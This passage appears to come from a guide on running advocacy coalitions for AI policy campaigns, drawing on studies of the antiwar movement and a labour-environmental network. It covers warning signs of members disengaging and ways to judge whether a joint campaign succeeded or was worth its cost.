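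Heaney and Rojas argue that many Democrats had been marching against a Republican president as much as against the war. These Democrats began to leave the antiwar movement after their party won Congress in 2006, and more left when it won the presidency in 2008. Between January and November 2009, the share of demonstrators who were Democrats fell from 37% to 19%, while the share from smaller parties rose from 16% to 34%. Broad coalitions such as United for Peace and Justice lost people and money, and smaller, more radical ones took their place.

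The percentages need careful interpretation because the researchers questioned different people at each protest. If radical groups organised more of the later protests, fewer Democrats would have turned up whatever they thought of Obama. The financial crisis also gave people something else to worry about. But these factors don't account for the collapse in numbers, which came so soon after the elections, with the wars still going on, that the timing supports Heaney and Rojas's explanation.

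Democrats won back control of Congress in the midterm elections, nine days before the four non-profits filed their lawsuit. President Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so some people who joined the campaigns mainly because they dislike him might now leave the matter to the new majority. AI groups have more conservative supporters than the antiwar movement did, and those supporters don't have that reason to leave. An organiser could check whether people are leaving for this reason by looking at who stops coming to meetings in early 2027.

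Brian Obach's *The Wisconsin Labor-Environmental Network* (1999) follows that coalition of unions and environmental groups through its ten years, starting in the early 1980s. The Reagan administration was then trying to weaken rules that protected both workers and the environment, and having a shared opponent helped bring the two sides together. The network broke up when the unions' support dwindled, because the environmental groups had no organisation of their own that could take over.

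One case can't show how common this is, but anybody could have seen the weakness while the network was still healthy by asking what would happen if the unions withdrew their staff. The Pro-Human AI Coalition could usefully ask the same question, as could any alliance in which one member pays most of the wages. A coalition that could not survive for six months without its main supporter needs a reserve, or at least a second organisation with access to the mailing list.

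Some coalitions end because they have done what they set out to do. The partnership behind the London march, for example, had nothing left to organise after the march. It helps to agree at the start on what would end the work, who keeps the supporters' contact details and what happens to any leftover money. Without such an agreement, members tend to leave one at a time, and the last member is left with the coalition's bills and its name.

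### Signs of trouble

A member group that is losing interest seldom says so. It is more likely to send junior staff to meetings, complain about who gets credit, or start meeting officials without telling the others, though each of these can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Reason to worry |
|---|---|---|
| A member sends a junior colleague | The meeting is routine, or the director is busy elsewhere | The colleague can't commit to anything for months on end |
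| Members argue over credit | A press release left somebody out by mistake | The argument returns whenever a funder is about to award grants |
| A member meets officials alone | It has other business with them | Its partners first hear about the meeting from the officials |

When a member meets separately with officials, the coalition needs to respond quickest. A child-safety group may be doing nothing wrong by discussing an exemption for child-safety laws with a senator's staff, but its partners could be campaigning against the same bill that week. A simple rule is that members may meet anyone they like, but must tell the others within a day if the joint campaign came up. They don't have to report the rest of the conversation.

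Arguments about credit are easier to deal with early, while people still remember who did what. If a member group has sent the same junior colleague to three meetings and every decision has had to wait, the coalition's organiser could privately ask the group's director whether it still wants to take part. The group may support the aim but be unable to spare the staff. It could then keep lending its name but stop attending meetings, which is less damaging than having the coalition wait for work that will never arrive.

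Silence is a better warning sign than open disagreement. When nobody objects to a weak draft of a bill, some of its sponsors may have stopped reading. Sponsors can argue for a week over an amendment because they all care what it says.

### Tests of success

The most important test is whether policy changed, but it needs a date and a baseline. SB 1047 failed this test in 2024. SB 53 partly met it in 2025, since developers now have to publish safety policies but don't have to pay for outside audits. Before a campaign starts, its members should write down which law, contract or company practice they want to change and what they would accept as a partial success. Otherwise they will be tempted to judge the campaign afterwards by whichever result looks best. The four plaintiffs would face this temptation if a court rejected the freeze but ordered the companies to disclose internal safety reports.

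The coalition should next check whether companies and its own members kept their promises. Companies may announce a policy and never carry it out, as food companies did with chicken. Members can fall short too. If a union promised two organisers for six months and sent one for three, the campaign got a quarter of the organiser time it had planned for. Even if the campaign wins, the coalition should find out why a promise was broken, because its members will rely on similar promises next time.

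The hardest test of a joint campaign is whether the result justified the effort compared with acting alone. Suppose three groups working separately would each spend 40 working days on a bill, or 120 in all, and give it a 20% chance of passing. A joint campaign, with its extra meetings, would take 70 days from each group, or 210 in all, and raise the chance to 35%. The extra 90 days would add 15 percentage points.

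Whether that is worth the time depends on what else the groups could do with it. If the same 90 days would raise the chance of passing another, equally valuable bill by 20 points, they should campaign separately on the first bill and use the time saved to work on the second. If their best alternative is writing more newsletters, they should work together. The percentages will be guesses, and a coalition's staff will usually guess high because their jobs depend on the answer. Someone outside the coalition should make a separate estimate before the campaign begins and keep it where the members can't revise it.
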